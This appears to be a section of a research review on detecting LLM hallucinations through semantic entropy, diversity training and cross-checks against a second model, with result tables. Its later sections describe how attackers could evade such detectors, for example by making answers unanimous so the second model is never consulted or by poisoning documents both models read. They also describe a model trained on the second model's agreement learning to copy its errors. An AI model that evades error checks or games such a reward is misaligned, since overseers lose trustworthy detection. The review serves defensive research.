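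Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers, where "unsupported" means that a web search had failed to support the claim. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first claim in a run of unsupported ones.

| Model | First unsupported claim | Those directly after it |
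|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

There were also far more later claims (10,900) than first claims (2,858). A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore tend to miss later claims more often. How many more it would miss also depends on the entropy of true claims at the same points in the text, which this comparison leaves out.

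Chakrabarti explains the drop by comparing the model with a stronger one. For each possible next token x, let δ(x) be the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the stronger model's. The average of δ², weighted by the model's own probabilities, splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (C − H)² + Var[δ]

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. C, the cross-entropy, measures how improbable the stronger model finds the tokens that the first model would choose. Chakrabarti calls the first part bias and the second part risk. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Its entropy is then 0.33, whatever the stronger model's probabilities are:

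| Stronger model's probabilities | Model's entropy H | Bias, (C − H)² | Risk, Var[δ] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.33 | 3.09 | 1.74 |

H is the only quantity in the equation that can be calculated from the first model's own probabilities, and it appears only in the bias. The risk depends on the probability the stronger model assigns to every candidate token, which a detector that samples only from the first model cannot observe directly.

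The equation doesn't prove that such a detector must fail, because entropy and risk could still rise and fall together. They did so at the start of a run of false claims, but afterwards entropy halved within one token, while risk took three to five tokens to halve. The stronger model, usually a larger one from the same family, is also only a stand-in for the truth.

To test whether risk causes later errors, Chakrabarti changed the token probabilities during generation so that δ varied less while its average stayed the same. With the best setting for each of six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This supports the explanation, but a model couldn't use the method alone because it needs the stronger model's probabilities throughout generation.

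### What ordinary errors can reveal about attacks

Measurements like these set a limit on how well a detector can do against an attacker, because the attacker can always leave the model unchanged and look for questions on which it is already consistently wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* reports that LLaMA-3-8B gave the same answer ten times out of ten for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. An attacker who only needs the model to say something false could use one of these questions without further optimization, though getting a particular false answer may take more work.

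Tulu 3 almost never gave ten answers that fell into one cluster, but nobody tried to find a prompt or fine-tuning method that would make it do so. The measurements therefore can't show how much an attacker would gain by finding one.

These measurements also don't show what would happen if training rewarded agreement directly. When all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, a reward for right answers has no direct effect, but a majority-vote reward still favours the most common answer. The loss of variety in ordinarily trained models is therefore a poor guide to the loss under a majority-vote reward.

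### Training for varied answers

The researchers who counted the repeated hallucinations then tried to make them more varied. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to 10,000 examples, with several wordings of the same right answer for each question. After that, they used preference tuning to favour lists of varied wordings over lists of near-copies.

Although the training examples varied only in wording, the fine-tuned models' wrong answers began to vary in meaning. The variation in meaning among right answers changed much less, which widened the gap that semantic entropy uses to tell right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.839.

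Much of the improvement came from fine-tuning in general, since ordinary fine-tuning raised the same score to 0.803. Averaged over all three models and three question sets, AUROC was 0.71 before training, 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.76 after both stages of diversity training. Diversity training beat ordinary fine-tuning in all nine comparisons, sometimes only slightly. Fine-tuning can change which questions a model gets wrong, so the scores before and after don't cover exactly the same errors.

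### Checking against a second model

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested how much a better formula could improve hallucination detection based on a model's own samples. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict hallucinations from a table showing how strongly each of ten answers implied each of the others. The best existing formulas performed almost as well as the network, which suggests that comparing answers in this way has little room for improvement.

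Comparing the model's answers with those of a second model did help. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the question set. Even a weaker second model helped, as long as the detector still used the first model's agreement with itself.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues consult the second model only when agreement among the first model's answers is in a middle range. This retained 95% of the gain while skipping the second model on 13.5% to 28% of questions. However, the method accepts highly consistent answers without checking them against the second model. Those include the confident errors that can't be detected from the first model alone, and an attacker who made the answers unanimous would avoid the second model altogether. Anyone expecting an attack would do better to check those answers too.

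Zhang and colleagues tested rewording and a second model separately for SAC3. The first two columns below give AUROC on general questions. The last two give the share of false answers caught in tests about prime numbers and about US senators, where every answer was false.

| Check on GPT-3.5 Turbo | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, same model | 0.742 | 0.705 | 48% | 30% |
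| Reworded question, same model | 0.813 | 0.772 | 93% | 97% |
| Second model, with rewording | 0.880 | 0.727 | 94% | 46% |
| All cross-checks combined | 0.870 | 0.772 | 99% | 86% |

The second model, Guanaco-33B, did badly on the senator questions because it refused to answer many of them. The results for primes and senators are somewhat artificial because the researchers wrote the false answers themselves and all questions of the same type had the same right answer.

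How much a second model helps detect errors depends on which questions it can answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested scores based on a second model in place of the first model's own entropy. OLMo-7B answered 39% of questions correctly, and its entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.774. The best score based on Mistral-7B, which answered 66% correctly, had an AUROC of 0.883. For Qwen-7B, which answered 59% correctly, the model's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.823, while the best score based on the slightly more accurate Llama-3-8B reached only 0.748. Combining the second model's score with the first model's entropy, as Xue and colleagues did, might have helped even for Qwen.

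### Errors that models share

Comparing two models' answers can't expose an error that both make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two closely related Llama models and over 99.8% for two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer. More accurate models tended to agree more often on their errors, so a more accurate second model may be less independent than expected.

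Models' errors overlap much less on other tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models judge whether an AI agent's work met written requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If these figures are shares of all the errors that either model in a pair made, and both models made equally many, each would repeat about 28% of the other's errors on research tasks and 34% on coding tasks. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), 8.54% of legal claims were misjudged by at least three of seven models, but only 0.24% by all seven.

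One set of results measures how often two models fail on the same question, and the other measures how often their wrong answers match when both fail. Two models may rarely fail together but nearly always give the same wrong answer when they do. To evaluate a detector, we need to know how often the second model repeats the first model's error, which depends on both rates.

Whether models make the same error also depends on its cause. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied code in which models referred to software components that don't exist. It found that 55% of the invented modules appeared in more than one model's code, compared with only 25% of the other invented components. The paper suggests that the shared errors come from gaps common to many models' training data. An attacker facing two models would naturally choose errors with a common cause like this.

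Two runs of the same model are less independent than runs of two different models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Some of this difference may be due to how many problems each model found.

### The remedies under optimization

None of the experiments supporting these remedies included an attacker who adapted to them or a training process that rewarded passing the check. CORVUS's recommendation to consult a second model is also untested. We can still infer where each remedy is likely to be weak.

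The effects of diversity training are stored in the model's weights, so anyone who can edit the weights can try to undo them. Later training that rewards agreement would also work against them. An attacker who can only write prompts would have to overcome the added variety, and it is unknown how hard that would be.

A second model offers protection against someone who can alter only the first. If a developer fine-tunes one model to give a false date, an unaltered model that has learned the right date will usually still give it. But if an attacker plants a false statement in a document given to both models, both may repeat it. An attacker might also find a prompt that makes both answer wrongly, as attackers have found images that several separately trained classifiers mislabel.

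The protection would also weaken if developers trained the first model with the second model's agreement as a reward, because the first could earn that reward by copying the second's mistakes. Using a separate model only for checking, and not in training, would avoid this problem except where that model had the same misconceptions from the start.
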